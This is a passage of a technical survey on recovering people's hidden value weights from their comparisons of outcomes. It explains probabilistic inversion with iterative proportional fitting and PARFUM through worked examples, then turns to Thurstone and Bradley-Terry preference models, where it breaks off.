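# Recovering latent value weights from judgments about observable outcomes

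## Hidden weights and the judgments they produce

A value weight is a number that represents how much one consideration, such as safety, counts relative to others, such as cost, in evaluating an outcome. Risk analysts, health economists and designers of AI systems use these weights to rank many options, including ones nobody has looked at yet. The weights are hard to determine because nobody can observe them, and a person who knows at once which of two plans she prefers may be unable to say whether safety matters twice or three times as much as cost.

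The alternative is to ask people to compare, rank or choose between concrete outcomes, and then to infer the weights that would have produced their answers. Three research traditions have developed methods for this: probabilistic inversion, from risk analysis; preference learning, which goes back to the psychology of comparison and to market research; and inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning.

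### The additive model

An outcome is anything an analyst can put in front of people for judgment: a plan for coastal defence, a state of health, an outbreak of disease. A criterion is one respect in which people value outcomes, and a score records how well an outcome does on one criterion. Most of the work in this field combines scores and weights in the simplest way available, as a weighted sum:

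u(a) = Σ w_j c_j(a) = w_1 c_1(a) + w_2 c_2(a) + … + w_n c_n(a)

Here c_j(a) is the score of outcome a on criterion j, w_j is the weight of that criterion, and u(a) is the value of the outcome to the person who holds the weights. The weights are usually non-negative and sum to one, so each is a share of a fixed total. Together they form the person's weight vector.

*Discrete Decisions with Model Validation using Probabilistic Inversion* (Neslo, 2011) applies the model to health states defined by six criteria, including mobility and pain, each with three levels. This gives 3^6 = 729 possible states, and six weights per person replace 729 separate valuations.

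In this model an outcome's scores are the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights, which they apply to every outcome. In *Stakeholder Preference Elicitation*, Cooke (2005) therefore has experts score the options, while stakeholders, the people with an interest in the decision, compare them. Scores in different units first need a common scale. In *Probabilistic Inversion in Priority Setting of Emerging Zoonoses*, Kurowicka, Bucura and colleagues (2010) used nine criteria for the threat from animal-borne diseases, with units including days, percentages and millions of euros. They took logarithms of four criteria, then rescaled all nine to run from 0 to 1.

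Machine-learning researchers use the same structure under other names. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, call the scores a "grounding" and the weight vector a "value system". They assume that people in a society nearly agree on the grounding, and let the weights vary. If two people disagree about how safe a plan is, an analyst who gives them both the same safety score will mistake this for a disagreement about how much safety matters.

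The weighted sum is also an assumption. Cooke's counterexample is a polluting factory that a reasonable person might want to close when unemployment is low and pollution is high, but keep open when unemployment is high and pollution is low. A weighted sum of linear scores cannot produce this pattern, because closing the factory always trades the same loss of jobs for the same gain in clean air. If closure matters only through its effects on jobs and air, the counterexample is less damaging than Cooke suggests, because a sum can reproduce the pattern when its scores treat each further step of unemployment or pollution as worse than the last. If closing the factory has a value of its own that depends on circumstances, no sum can represent the person's preferences. Neslo notes that an analyst can add squared and interaction terms and still solve for the parameters.

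### From weights to answers: plans A, B and C

A weight vector and the scores determine how a person with those weights should answer any question about the outcomes. The rule that computes these answers is called the forward map. The problem is to work backwards from the answers to the weights.

A small example shows what this involves. There are two criteria, safety with weight w and cost with weight 1 − w, and a high score on cost means a cheap plan. Plan A scores (1, 0), perfectly safe and as expensive as possible. Plan B scores (0, 1), and plan C is a compromise at (0.6, 0.6). The values are therefore

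u(A) = w, u(B) = 1 − w, u(C) = 0.6w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6.

Plan C is worth 0.6 to everybody. A beats B for people with w above 0.5, A beats C for people with w above 0.6, and B beats C for people with w below 0.4. Those three thresholds cut the line of possible weights into four pieces, shown here with the ranking that each produces, best plan first:

```
0                      0.4   0.5   0.6                      1
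|-----------------------|-----|-----|-----------------------|
           BCA            CBA   CAB            ACB
```

Each piece is a response cell, the set of all weight vectors that produce the same answers to the questions asked. (A person exactly on a threshold is indifferent between two plans.) Someone at w = 0.65 and someone at w = 0.95 care about safety to very different degrees, but they answer these three questions identically.

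Three yes-or-no comparisons allow eight patterns of answers, but only four appear on the line. Two of the missing patterns are circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The other two rank C last, which is impossible for any weight because w and 1 − w cannot both exceed 0.6.

Now suppose that in a survey of a population, 50% prefer A to B, 45% prefer A to C, and 45% prefer B to C. If everyone's answers exactly match their weights, the people who prefer A to C are in the rightmost cell and those who prefer B to C are in the leftmost. The remaining 10% are split evenly between the two middle cells, because half the population prefers A to B. From left to right, the cells hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the population.

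### Why analysts avoid asking for the weights

An argument from engineering supports inferring w from people's judgments, even though asking them for w would be quicker. Kraan and Bedford (2005), in *Probabilistic Inversion of Expert Judgments in the Quantification of Model Uncertainty*, hold that experts can be expected to assess only observable quantities, not abstract model parameters. Kraan (2002), in *Probabilistic Inversion in Uncertainty Analysis and related topics*, counts a quantity as observable if some physically possible procedure would determine its value, even an impractical one. Kraan's example is the sideways spread of a plume released into the air, which modellers describe as A × z^B at a distance z downwind. The unit of A is metres to the power 1 − B, so it changes with B, and A has no obvious physical meaning. But a tracer experiment can measure the spread at one kilometre.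 Analysts therefore ask experts about the spread and work out A and B themselves, so the experts don't have to believe the formula.

Cooke makes the same distinction for preferences. If John prefers closing the dirty factory to keeping it open, he shows this by voting to close it. If his preference for closing is nine times as strong, it is unclear what he would do differently. Cooke's ratio compares options, not criteria, but the claim that safety matters nine times as much as cost has the same problem. Within the additive model, though, a weight does have a behavioural meaning. A weight of w = 0.6 means exactly that a person is indifferent between A and C. Because this is a fact about two plans, the natural way to learn it is to ask about the plans.

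Neslo gives three further reasons. First, people choose outcomes, such as the state of health a treatment leads to, rather than attributes. Second, the value of an attribute depends on which others are on the list. Someone who weighs "mobility" has to know what "self-care" and "usual activities" cover, or she will count the same hardship twice. Third, it is unclear how anyone would check weights that people assign to attributes directly. With choices between outcomes, researchers can fit the weights to some of the answers and test whether they predict the rest.

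Weights also depend on the range of each scale. Suppose that the plans under discussion cost between nothing and €10 million, and that a person's weights on safety and cost are 0.5 each. If the most expensive plans drop out and the cost scale now runs only to €5 million, a full swing on cost is worth half of what it was. Her weights should then become 2/3 for safety and 1/3 for cost, although her values have not changed. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that subjects adjusted their weights too little under both methods tested, though the bias was smaller with a regression procedure than when subjects stated ratios directly. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that direct ratings of importance were insensitive to the range.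 An analyst who has inferred the weights from choices can correct them by arithmetic.

People often have some knowledge of their own weights, which weakens the most obvious reason for inferring those weights instead of asking for them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported the weights they had used. For the average participant, reported weights correlated with the weights fitted to the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them only lowers the correlations to 0.75 and 0.82. Individual participants'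 accuracy ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, were more pessimistic about how well people know their own weights when choosing a school. Average correlations between stated and inferred weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across their studies, and the two sets of weights predicted different choices in 16 to 21% of decisions. In the first study, even simulated respondents who knew their weights exactly reached a correlation of only 0.79, compared with 0.52 for real respondents.

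The two sets of correlations are not directly comparable because Morris and colleagues correlated weights across attributes within each person, while Cash and Oppenheimer correlated them across people for each attribute. A tenant may know that size matters more to her than traffic without knowing whether she cares about size more than other tenants do. Only knowledge of how one compares with others would raise Cash and Oppenheimer's correlations, and an analyst needs that knowledge to tell stakeholders apart.

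So people probably know a fair amount about their weights, at least when they have just made a hundred choices and the options stay within a fixed range. The case for inferring weights depends more on the trouble with ranges, overlapping criteria and being able to check the result.

Judgments about outcomes also have drawbacks. Neslo's 729 health states form 265,356 pairs, far too many to ask about, and Neslo says people can rank at most seven at a time. The answers are not always stable either. When Kurowicka and colleagues included the same hypothetical diseases in more than one group for ranking, only one of eleven experts ordered them the same way every time.

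### Two kinds of elicited distribution

The phrase "elicited distribution" has two meanings in this literature, and the difference affects what any inferred distribution of weights is about.

In Kraan's work the distribution describes uncertainty about a quantity. Each expert gives a median for the plume's spread at a certain distance, a low value that she thinks the true spread has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. When the experts' assessments for one kilometre are combined with equal weight, the median is 172 metres and the 5% and 95% points are 65 and 346 metres. A measurement could help to settle any disagreement between the experts.

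In the survey about plans A, B and C, the distribution describes a population. The 45% figure means that 45 people in every hundred prefer A to C, and they may all be quite certain. It does not mean that anybody is 45% confident in A. Neslo and Cooke (2011), in *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, insist on this difference. Observation can bring people's beliefs into agreement, but it does not do the same for their utilities, the values they attach to outcomes. Neslo and Cooke call the search for a single utility function for a group "a fool's errand" and instead try to find the distribution of utility functions across the group. Kurowicka and colleagues take the same view even of experts, treating each as having her own weight vector and the panel as a distribution over weight vectors.

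Researchers built probabilistic inversion for the first kind of distribution and later applied it to the second. The mathematics is the same for both, because the weight of a person picked at random from a population is a random quantity, just as an uncertain coefficient is. But the two distributions have different interpretations. A good measurement of the plume should narrow the experts' distribution, whereas surveying more people gives a more precise estimate of the population's spread but no reason to expect that spread to shrink.

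Neslo points out another ambiguity in percentages from a population. If half of the respondents choose A over B, the population may consist of two camps with firm and opposite preferences, or everyone may be indifferent and choosing at random. In the example, the other two answers help distinguish these cases. People who are indifferent between A and B have w = 0.5, which makes A and B worth 0.5 each and C worth 0.6, so they would choose C over A every time, not 55% of the time. This assumes that people always choose the plan they value more. If they sometimes err, the respondents could still be nearly identical.

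### Three ways back to the weights

The three methods differ in what they take in and in what they return.

Probabilistic inversion takes the percentages, the forward map and a starting distribution over weights. It returns a distribution over weights that reproduces the percentages when the analyst passes it through the forward map.

Preference learning allows for some error in each comparison and typically returns the single weight vector that makes all the answers together most probable.

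Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, the numerical value that a person or machine appears to pursue, from their behaviour. That behaviour is usually recorded as sequences of actions in a setting whose workings the analyst knows. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

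## How probabilistic inversion fits a distribution of weights

Probabilistic inversion comes from the study of nuclear accidents. In the 1990s the Commission of the European Communities and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran a joint project on the computer codes that predict the consequences of an accident. The analysts needed probability distributions for the codes' parameters, but many of these, like A and B in the plume formula, were parameters that nobody could sensibly ask an expert about.

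Kraan worked through the plume case in full. The experts had given 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the sideways spread at five distances, from 500 metres to 30 kilometres downwind. At each distance, these percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which hold 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the probability. Kraan then looked for a joint distribution of A and B under which A × z^B falls in each interval with the right probability. The distribution has to fit all five distances at once because a single pair (A, B) determines the spread at every distance.

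Kraan's program assigned a probability to each of 900 pairs of parameter values. At 30 kilometres, the fitted distribution had a median spread of 2,830 metres, with 5% and 95% points of 1,110 and 8,170 metres, compared with the experts' combined figures of 2,820, 1,100 and 8,250. The fit also produced a rank correlation of about −0.9 between A and B, although nobody had asked the experts how the two were related. The correlation arises because a high A without a low B would make the plume far wider than the experts think.

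Later studies applied the same method to other subjects. Oppenheimer, Little and Cooke (2016) applied it to ice loss from Antarctica. The stakeholder studies replaced A and B with a weight vector, and the experts' probabilities with the shares of a population.

### What counts as an inverse

Let X be a random quantity, G the forward map and Y the observable. Neslo calls X a probabilistic inverse of G at Y if G(X) has the same distribution as Y. In the example with plans A, B and C, X is the weight w of a person picked at random, G turns w into three answers, and Y is the pattern of answers in the population.

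There may be many probabilistic inverses, or none, whereas an ordinary function has at most one inverse. Kraan gives a simple example with two parameters, x_1 and x_2, and a model that outputs x_1 − x_2. If the output is certain to be zero, every distribution over pairs with x_1 = x_2 is an inverse.

Analysts also seldom know the whole distribution of Y. A survey usually reports a percentage for each question, but not how answers to different questions are related. Neslo's definition therefore has a second form, in which the distribution of Y may be any member of a set, such as all distributions that match the reported percentages. Jiang, Butler and colleagues (2026) study this form for physical models in *Iterative Data-Consistent Inversion with Multiple Push-forward Constraints*, and note that the separate data sets need not be recorded jointly. In a survey, different people can therefore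 answer different questions, as long as each group is a fair sample of the same population.

### Reweighting instead of inverting

Despite the name, the algorithms now in use never run the model backwards. Du, Kurowicka and Cooke (2006), in *Techniques for Generic Probabilistic Inversion*, describe a procedure that needs only the forward map. Applied to weights, it goes as follows:

1. Draw a large number of weight vectors from a starting distribution, and give each the same probability.
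2. Apply the forward map to each weight vector to find how a person with those weights would answer.
3. For each answer, add up the probabilities of the samples that give it, and compare the total with the survey.
4. Raise the probabilities of samples whose answers are too rare, lower those of samples whose answers are too common, and return to step 3 until the totals agree.

Kraan's own program worked backwards from the model's outputs to find a region of parameter values worth sampling. Du and colleagues object that this can take a great deal of computation and is too difficult for some models.

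The usual rule for step 4 is iterative proportional fitting (IPF), which corrects the probabilities for one question at a time and cycles through the questions repeatedly. IPF is much older than probabilistic inversion. Neslo credits Kruithof with first describing it and Deming and Stephan with rediscovering it. Deming and Stephan published it in 1940 for survey samples that over- or underrepresented some groups of the population. They reweighted the sample until its totals matched the census. Probabilistic inversion reweights a sample of imaginary people in the same way, and the analyst knows their value weights because the analyst generated them.

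Neslo also considered a more direct method, in which an analyst finds the set of weight vectors that would produce each stakeholder's ranking and spreads the probability evenly over the union of these sets. This fails for people who contradict themselves, since no weight vector produces their rankings. Reweighting uses the percentages for the whole group, so the analyst can still look for the distribution that comes closest to them.

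### Ten samples by hand

Neslo illustrates the procedure with four alternatives, a1 to a4. Each stakeholder picks a favourite from a1, a2 and a3, and then a favourite from a2, a3 and a4. In the first set, a1 gets 50% of the choices, a2 gets 30% and a3 gets 20%. In the second, a2 gets 25%, a3 gets 50% and a4 gets 25%.

Each sample in the example is a "virtual stakeholder" with four utilities, drawn at random between 0 and 1. With a weighted sum, the analyst would draw weights instead and calculate the four utilities from them, and the rest would be the same. Sample 8 has utilities of 0.87, 0.66, 0.43 and 0.32 for the four alternatives, so its top choice is a1 in the first group and a2 in the second. The example uses ten samples, which are enough to follow every step but far too few for real work.

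Each sample starts with probability 0.1. Two samples give a1 as the choice from the first group, three give a2 and five give a3, so the shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, while the targets are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. IPF multiplies each sample's probability by the target share of its choice divided by the current share. This raises the probability of each a1 sample to 0.1 × 0.5/0.2 = 0.25, leaves each a2 sample at 0.1, and lowers each a3 sample to 0.1 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.04.

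The first group now fits, but the second does not, because its shares have become 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14. IPF therefore multiplies them by 0.25/0.45, 0.5/0.41 and 0.25/0.14. The second group then fits, but the first no longer does, because the share of a1 falls back to 0.444. This error is smaller than the original one and shrinks with every round. The table shows the probability of each individual sample.

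| Samples | Picks | Start | After first group | After second group | IPF, final | PARFUM, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 6, 7 | a3, a3 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.0488 | 0.0363 | 0.0363 |
| 2 | a3, a4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.0714 | 0.0550 | 0.0547 |
| 4 | a2, a4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1786 | 0.1950 | 0.1953 |
| 5, 10 | a2, a2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0556 | 0.0525 | 0.0524 |
| 8 | a1, a2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1389 | 0.1450 | 0.1453 |
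| 9 | a1, a3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3049 | 0.3550 | 0.3547 |

IPF matches both groups to seven decimal places after 17 rounds.

The last column comes from PARFUM, short for "parameter fitting for uncertain models", which Cooke introduced. Instead of correcting for the second group on top of the first, PARFUM starts both corrections from the same probabilities and averages the results. If p is the current distribution and p^(m) is what p becomes after a correction for question m alone, then with M questions the next distribution is

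p′ = (p^(1) + p^(2) + … + p^(M)) / M

In the first round, sample 8 would go to 0.25 for the first group and to 0.0833 for the second, so PARFUM averages them to 0.1667. Averaging shortens the steps, and PARFUM needs 75 rounds. The two answers are nearly the same here, with the mean utilities of the four alternatives differing by at most 0.0001.

Neslo prefers IPF for feasible problems because it is faster, and reserves PARFUM for judgments that conflict. The theory behind PARFUM is less complete. Du and colleagues prove that its steps shrink toward zero and that, if the problem is feasible, it can converge only to a distribution that fits. They do not prove that it converges. Neslo reports a proof of convergence by Matúš, which was still unpublished in 2011.

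### The closest distribution that fits

The percentages alone do not single out either answer in the table. Let t be the total probability of samples 1, 3, 6 and 7. If both groups fit, sample 8 has probability t, sample 9 has 0.5 − t, samples 5 and 10 together have 0.25 − t, sample 4 has 0.05 + t and sample 2 has 0.2 − t. Every t between 0 and 0.2 reproduces the stakeholders' choices exactly. IPF ends at t = 0.145.

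What distinguishes this value is that it keeps the final distribution as close as possible to the starting one. Closeness here means low relative information, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

I(q | p) = Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

where p_i is the probability of sample i at the start and q_i its probability afterwards. The sum is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as q piles probability onto samples that had little under p. Csiszár showed that cycling through the constraints leads to the distribution that minimises this quantity among all those that fit. Dykstra (1985), in *An Iterative Procedure for Obtaining I-Projections onto the Intersection of Convex Sets*, dates the theorem to 1975 and notes that it requires a finite sample space, a condition that any list of samples meets. Du and colleagues add the other requirement: some distribution must fit the constraints without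 using samples to which the start gives probability zero.

Lagrange multipliers show what this closest distribution looks like. Let a_ki be 1 if sample i gives answer k and 0 if it does not, and let b_k be the share of the population that gives answer k. The task is to minimise I(q | p) subject to Σ_i a_ki q_i = b_k for every k, with the q_i summing to one. The Lagrangian is

L = Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i) − Σ_k λ_k (Σ_i a_ki q_i − b_k) − μ (Σ_i q_i − 1)

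Setting the derivative with respect to q_i to zero gives

ln(q_i / p_i) + 1 − Σ_k λ_k a_ki − μ = 0

and therefore

q_i = p_i × e^(μ−1) × Π_k e^(λ_k a_ki)

The final probability of a sample is its starting probability multiplied by a constant and by one factor for each answer the sample implies. Relative information is convex and the constraints are linear, so any distribution of this form that meets the constraints minimizes relative information.

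IPF produces this form because it starts from p, and each step multiplies the probabilities of all samples with a given answer by the same number. After any number of steps, the result is still p times one factor per answer. If the steps converge to a distribution that meets all the constraints, that distribution must be the closest one. PARFUM adds distributions together, and a sum of such products is generally not a product of the same kind, so it ends up with a slightly different distribution.

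We can check the result with the ratio P(1, 3, 6, 7) × P(8) × P(4) / (P(9) × P(5, 10) × P(2)), where P is the total probability of the listed samples. Each answer's factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the factors cancel and the ratio must keep its starting value of (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 2. The ratio is 2.00 at t = 0.145 and about 2.03 for PARFUM.

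Why the steps settle down at all is a separate matter. Shi and Estep (2026), in *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration*, give an identity that explains most of it. If an IPF step takes p to p′, and r is any distribution that fits all the constraints at finite relative information from the start, then

I(r | p) = I(r | p′) + I(p′ | p)

This is Pythagoras's theorem with relative information in place of squared distance. Each step brings the current distribution closer to every distribution that fits, by the size of the step. The distance cannot fall below zero, so the steps must shrink toward zero.

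Samples that imply the same answers to every question get the same factors. Kraan proves that if the starting distribution is uniform, these samples all end with the same probability. Fitting the judgments can move probability from one response cell to another, but its distribution within a cell depends only on the starting distribution.

### Plans A, B and C

For the survey about the three plans, suppose the analyst starts from a uniform distribution of w between 0 and 1. The four response cells then have probabilities of 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, equal to their lengths. One cycle of IPF changes these probabilities as follows.

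| | BCA (w below 0.4) | CBA (0.4 to 0.5) | CAB (0.5 to 0.6) | ACB (above 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform start | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| After fitting A over B, 50% | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| After fitting A over C, 45% | 0.367 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.450 |
| After fitting B over C, 45% | 0.450 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.391 |
| Limit | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.450 |

The first correction changes nothing because the uniform start already splits evenly between A and B. The second raises the rightmost cell, where A beats C, from 0.40 to 0.45 and shrinks the other three in proportion. The third does the same for the leftmost cell, where B beats C, which lowers the rightmost cell to 0.391. Further cycles correct this, and after ten of them every cell is within half a percentage point of its limit.

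The limit agrees with the shares that follow from the survey by simple subtraction. The density is 0.45/0.4 = 1.125 in the outer cells and 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 in the middle ones:

```
density
1.125  |■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■            ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■
0.5    |■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■
       0                  0.4   0.5   0.6                   1   w
```

The solution also has the form that the Lagrange multipliers require. It is the starting density, which is 1 everywhere, multiplied by a constant of 0.5, by 2.25 wherever A beats C, and by another 2.25 wherever B beats C. The comparison between A and B contributes a factor of 1, because the factors for the other two comparisons already fit its answer.

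By symmetry the mean of w is 0.5. The variance is

2 × [0.5 × ∫ t² dt from 0 to 0.1 + 1.125 × ∫ t² dt from 0.1 to 0.5] ≈ 0.0933

where t is the distance from 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.31. For the uniform start it was 0.29. The survey has therefore moved the fitted population slightly outwards, towards people with a clear leaning one way or the other. The mean describes almost nobody in it: only a tenth of the population lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

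Cycling is necessary because the survey gives the percentages for each question separately. If it had recorded each person's full ranking, there would be only one constraint. Jiang and colleagues show that, in that case, multiplying once by the ratio of observed to predicted shares gives the closest distribution.

### Samples, questions and cycles

The arithmetic takes little compute. Shi and Estep give the work for N cycles as on the order of N × (tS + M), where S is the number of samples, t the number of constraints and M the total number of possible answers. The method also runs the forward map once for every sample and constraint. These runs take most of the compute if the map is a simulation of the atmosphere, but not if it is a weighted sum.

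In Neslo's health study, stakeholders ranked 17 health states in five overlapping groups of five. For each group, Neslo made a five-by-five table showing the share of people who put each state in each place, so the fit has to reproduce 125 percentages. These form 25 constraints, one for each state in each group, and each constraint covers five possible places. With 100,000 samples, a cycle takes about 2.5 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Du and colleagues add that a program can process the samples one at a time, without holding them all in memory.

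The harder requirement is that every response cell that needs probability must contain at least one sample, because reweighting cannot create samples. In the example, each middle cell covers a tenth of the line, so with ten samples from the uniform distribution, a given middle cell has a 35% chance of staying empty (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). If it does, no reweighting can reproduce the survey, even though the survey is consistent. With a hundred samples, the chance is below one in 30,000. But adding questions can split the cells further, and adding criteria enlarges the space that the samples have to fill. Kraan's five distances with four intervals each allow 4^5 = 1,024 combinations, more than the 900 samples in the fit, although the plume formula may rule out many of them.

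Kraan's results show that when coverage is thin, the fitted distribution depends on the region sampled. Five fits used the same expert judgments and formula, each with 900 samples from a differently chosen region. The median of A ranged from 0.165 to 0.246 across the fits, and its 95% point from 1.8 to 4.6.

Weighting the samples unevenly also reduces the effective sample size, commonly measured as 1 / Σ q_i². In Neslo's example, sample 9 ends up with more than a third of the probability, and the ten samples are equivalent to about five equally weighted ones. For plans A, B and C, the effective sample size falls by only 6%, because the survey results are close to what the uniform starting distribution predicts.

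The number of cycles needed depends on how much the questions overlap. Eckstein and Lakhal (2025), in *Exponential convergence of general iterative proportional fitting procedures*, prove that under certain conditions the error of IPF after n cycles is at most a constant times ρ^n, with ρ below 1. The main ones are that the reweighting stays within fixed bounds and that the constraints do not come arbitrarily close to duplicating one another. The guaranteed rate improves as the angle between the constraints grows. With two constraints, it depends on the ratio (1 + c)/(1 − c), where c is the cosine of that angle.

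For two yes-or-no questions, c is the size of the correlation between the answers. If the answers are uncorrelated, the ratio is 1, its best value. In the fitted population for plans A, B and C, the correlation between preferring A to B and preferring A to C is 0.90, which makes the ratio about 20. Everyone who prefers A to C also prefers A to B, so correcting the fit on one question worsens the fit on the other, and even this small problem takes more than ten cycles to settle. An analyst who can choose the questions therefore has a computational reason, as well as a statistical one, to avoid asking nearly the same thing twice.

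### Convergence beyond a finite list of answers

Csiszár's theorem covers comparisons and rankings, which have finitely many possible answers. It covers an observable that can take any value in a range, such as the price a person would pay, only if the analyst first sorts the values into intervals. Shi and Estep extend the theory to cover such observables directly. Their constraints have the same form as those in a survey, in that the distribution over parameters, passed through each of several maps, must match the data for that map.

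In the continuous case, the steps can become vanishingly small without the procedure converging, because infinitely many small steps can add up to endless drift. Shi and Estep prove convergence to the closest fitting distribution under three conditions. Some distribution that fits must lie at a finite relative information from the start. The reweighting factors must stay below a fixed bound throughout. The accumulated logarithms of the factors must be uniformly integrable, which roughly means that rare, extreme values cannot dominate their average.

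The last two conditions concern the whole infinite sequence of steps, so nobody can check them in advance. Shi and Estep therefore offer a substitute that refers only to the start. Let η bound the initial mismatch, as the range of the logarithm of the ratio between observed and predicted densities. Let δ bound the dependence between the observables, as the most that the distribution of all the others can shift when one of them changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. With t constraints, IPF converges if some number B greater than η satisfies

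δ ≤ (e^(B−η) − 1) / (e^((t−1)B) − 1)

This test is demanding because the right-hand side is always below 1/(t − 1). With three constraints, δ must be less than a half, and with five it must be less than a quarter. Plans A, B and C fail the test because δ is 0.83 under the uniform start, while the right-hand side never exceeds about 0.21. IPF still converges there, by the finite theorem. The substitute is a sufficient condition, so failing it is little evidence about whether IPF will work.

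Jiang and colleagues had already published a convergence proof for the same problem, which Shi and Estep consider incomplete. The proof treats the outputs of all the maps as one joint vector and applies a theorem about distributions with given margins. That theorem requires the joint distribution to have a density relative to the distribution the outputs would have if they were independent. If there are more outputs than parameters, it generally has no such density, because the outputs are confined to a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all output combinations. The dispute matters less in practice because both groups compute with a finite number of samples. Shi and Estep's own algorithm also sorts the data into intervals, and for that version they need only Csiszár's result.

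Shi and Estep used simulations to test how much a bad starting distribution affects the result. Their model is a decay curve, x e^(−θy), with two unknown parameters, x and y, whose true distribution has two peaks. They generated 10,000 parameter pairs from this distribution and gave the algorithm only the separate distributions of the curve's height at up to twelve settings of θ. Going from one setting to seven visibly improved the recovered distribution, and going from seven to twelve added little. They then centred the starting distribution about seven standard deviations from the main peak. The solution moved to the right place within a few cycles, but it took 425 cycles to converge and was less accurate than with the better start.

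Shi and Estep apply the method to real data from the Omicron wave of Covid-19 in 113 American counties that are home to universities and lie far from large cities. They use the standard SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people. The four unknowns here are the initial susceptible and infected shares and the transmission and removal rates. Each county has its own values, much as each stakeholder has her own weights, and the aim is to estimate how these values are distributed across counties. The data are five distributions of new cases per head, one for each of the five weeks from December 1, 2021. Starting from a uniform distribution, IPF converged in 79 cycles.

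The forecasts from the fitted distribution closely followed the average course of the wave. Their 90% band matched the spread between counties for about the first 40 days, then became much too wide. Some simulated outbreaks reached 60% of the population, while the real counties clustered around 10%. Three more weeks of data improved the forecasts considerably.

Shi and Estep attribute the excess width to how little the early weeks of a wave indicate about its later course. The form of the constraints may also have contributed. Each week enters as a separate distribution, so the fit ignores which counties had high counts several weeks in a row, although the case records contain this information. Reducing complete survey responses to one percentage per question loses the same kind of information.

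## How preference learning fits weights to comparisons

In probabilistic inversion, each simulated person chooses the outcome that her own weights favour, so if 45% of survey respondents prefer one outcome to another, differences in their weights explain the split. Preference learning attributes the same split to error, usually by assuming that a single weight vector produced all the answers and treating each comparison as a noisy measurement of the difference in value between two outcomes.

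### Thurstone and Bradley-Terry

The approach dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer. Thurstone concluded that each look at a specimen produces an impression that varies around a typical value S, and defined the scale so that these impressions follow a normal distribution. The separation between two specimens is then

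S_1 − S_2 = x_12 × √(σ_1² + σ_2² − 2rσ_1σ_2)

Here σ_1 and σ_2 are the spreads of the two impressions, and r is the correlation between them. The quantity x_12 is the share of judgments favouring specimen 1, converted into standard deviations, so it is 0 for 50% and −0.126 for 45%. In the simplest case, the spreads are equal and the correlation is zero, so the separation is 1.41 × x_12 in units of the common spread.

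Thurstone's law of comparative judgment applies most directly to one observer who judges each pair many times. To apply it to a group whose members each judge a pair once, an analyst must also assume that impressions are normally distributed across the group. Thurstone thought this assumption was probably safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting. He warned that it fails if the group is "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against some element of the specimen. Stakeholders in a public decision are often split by such prejudices.

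The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive strength V and sets the chance of preferring a to b at V(a)/(V(a) + V(b)). As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount, Zermelo first published it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If V(a) is e^(βu(a)) and u is a weighted sum of scores, the formula becomes

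P(a over b) = σ(β w·(c(a) − c(b))), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The product w·(c(a) − c(b)) gives the difference in value between a and b by multiplying each difference in score by its weight and adding the results. The noise parameter β sets how strongly the choice depends on that difference. At β = 0 both options are equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the one with the higher value approaches 1.

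Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the same formula from a model like Thurstone's, in which each option's value has an independent random error drawn from the Gumbel distribution instead of the normal. The Gumbel distribution describes the largest of many random quantities and the normal describes their average, so the result is Bradley-Terry if an impression reflects the strongest of many small stimuli, and Thurstone's model if it reflects their average. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits.

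### The likelihood and its gradient

Let d_i be the scores of the option chosen in comparison i minus the scores of the option rejected. If the errors in different comparisons are independent, the log-likelihood of all the answers is

ℓ = Σ_i ln σ(β w·d_i)

Only the product θ = βw appears in this formula. An analyst can therefore fit θ, take the sum of its entries as β, and divide by β to get weights that sum to one. The function is concave in θ, so a program that keeps climbing cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The direction of climb is the gradient:

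∂ℓ/∂θ = Σ_i (1 − σ(θ·d_i)) d_i

Each answer moves θ towards the criteria on which the chosen option did better. The factor in brackets is the probability the model gave to the opposite answer, so a surprising answer changes θ much more than an expected one.

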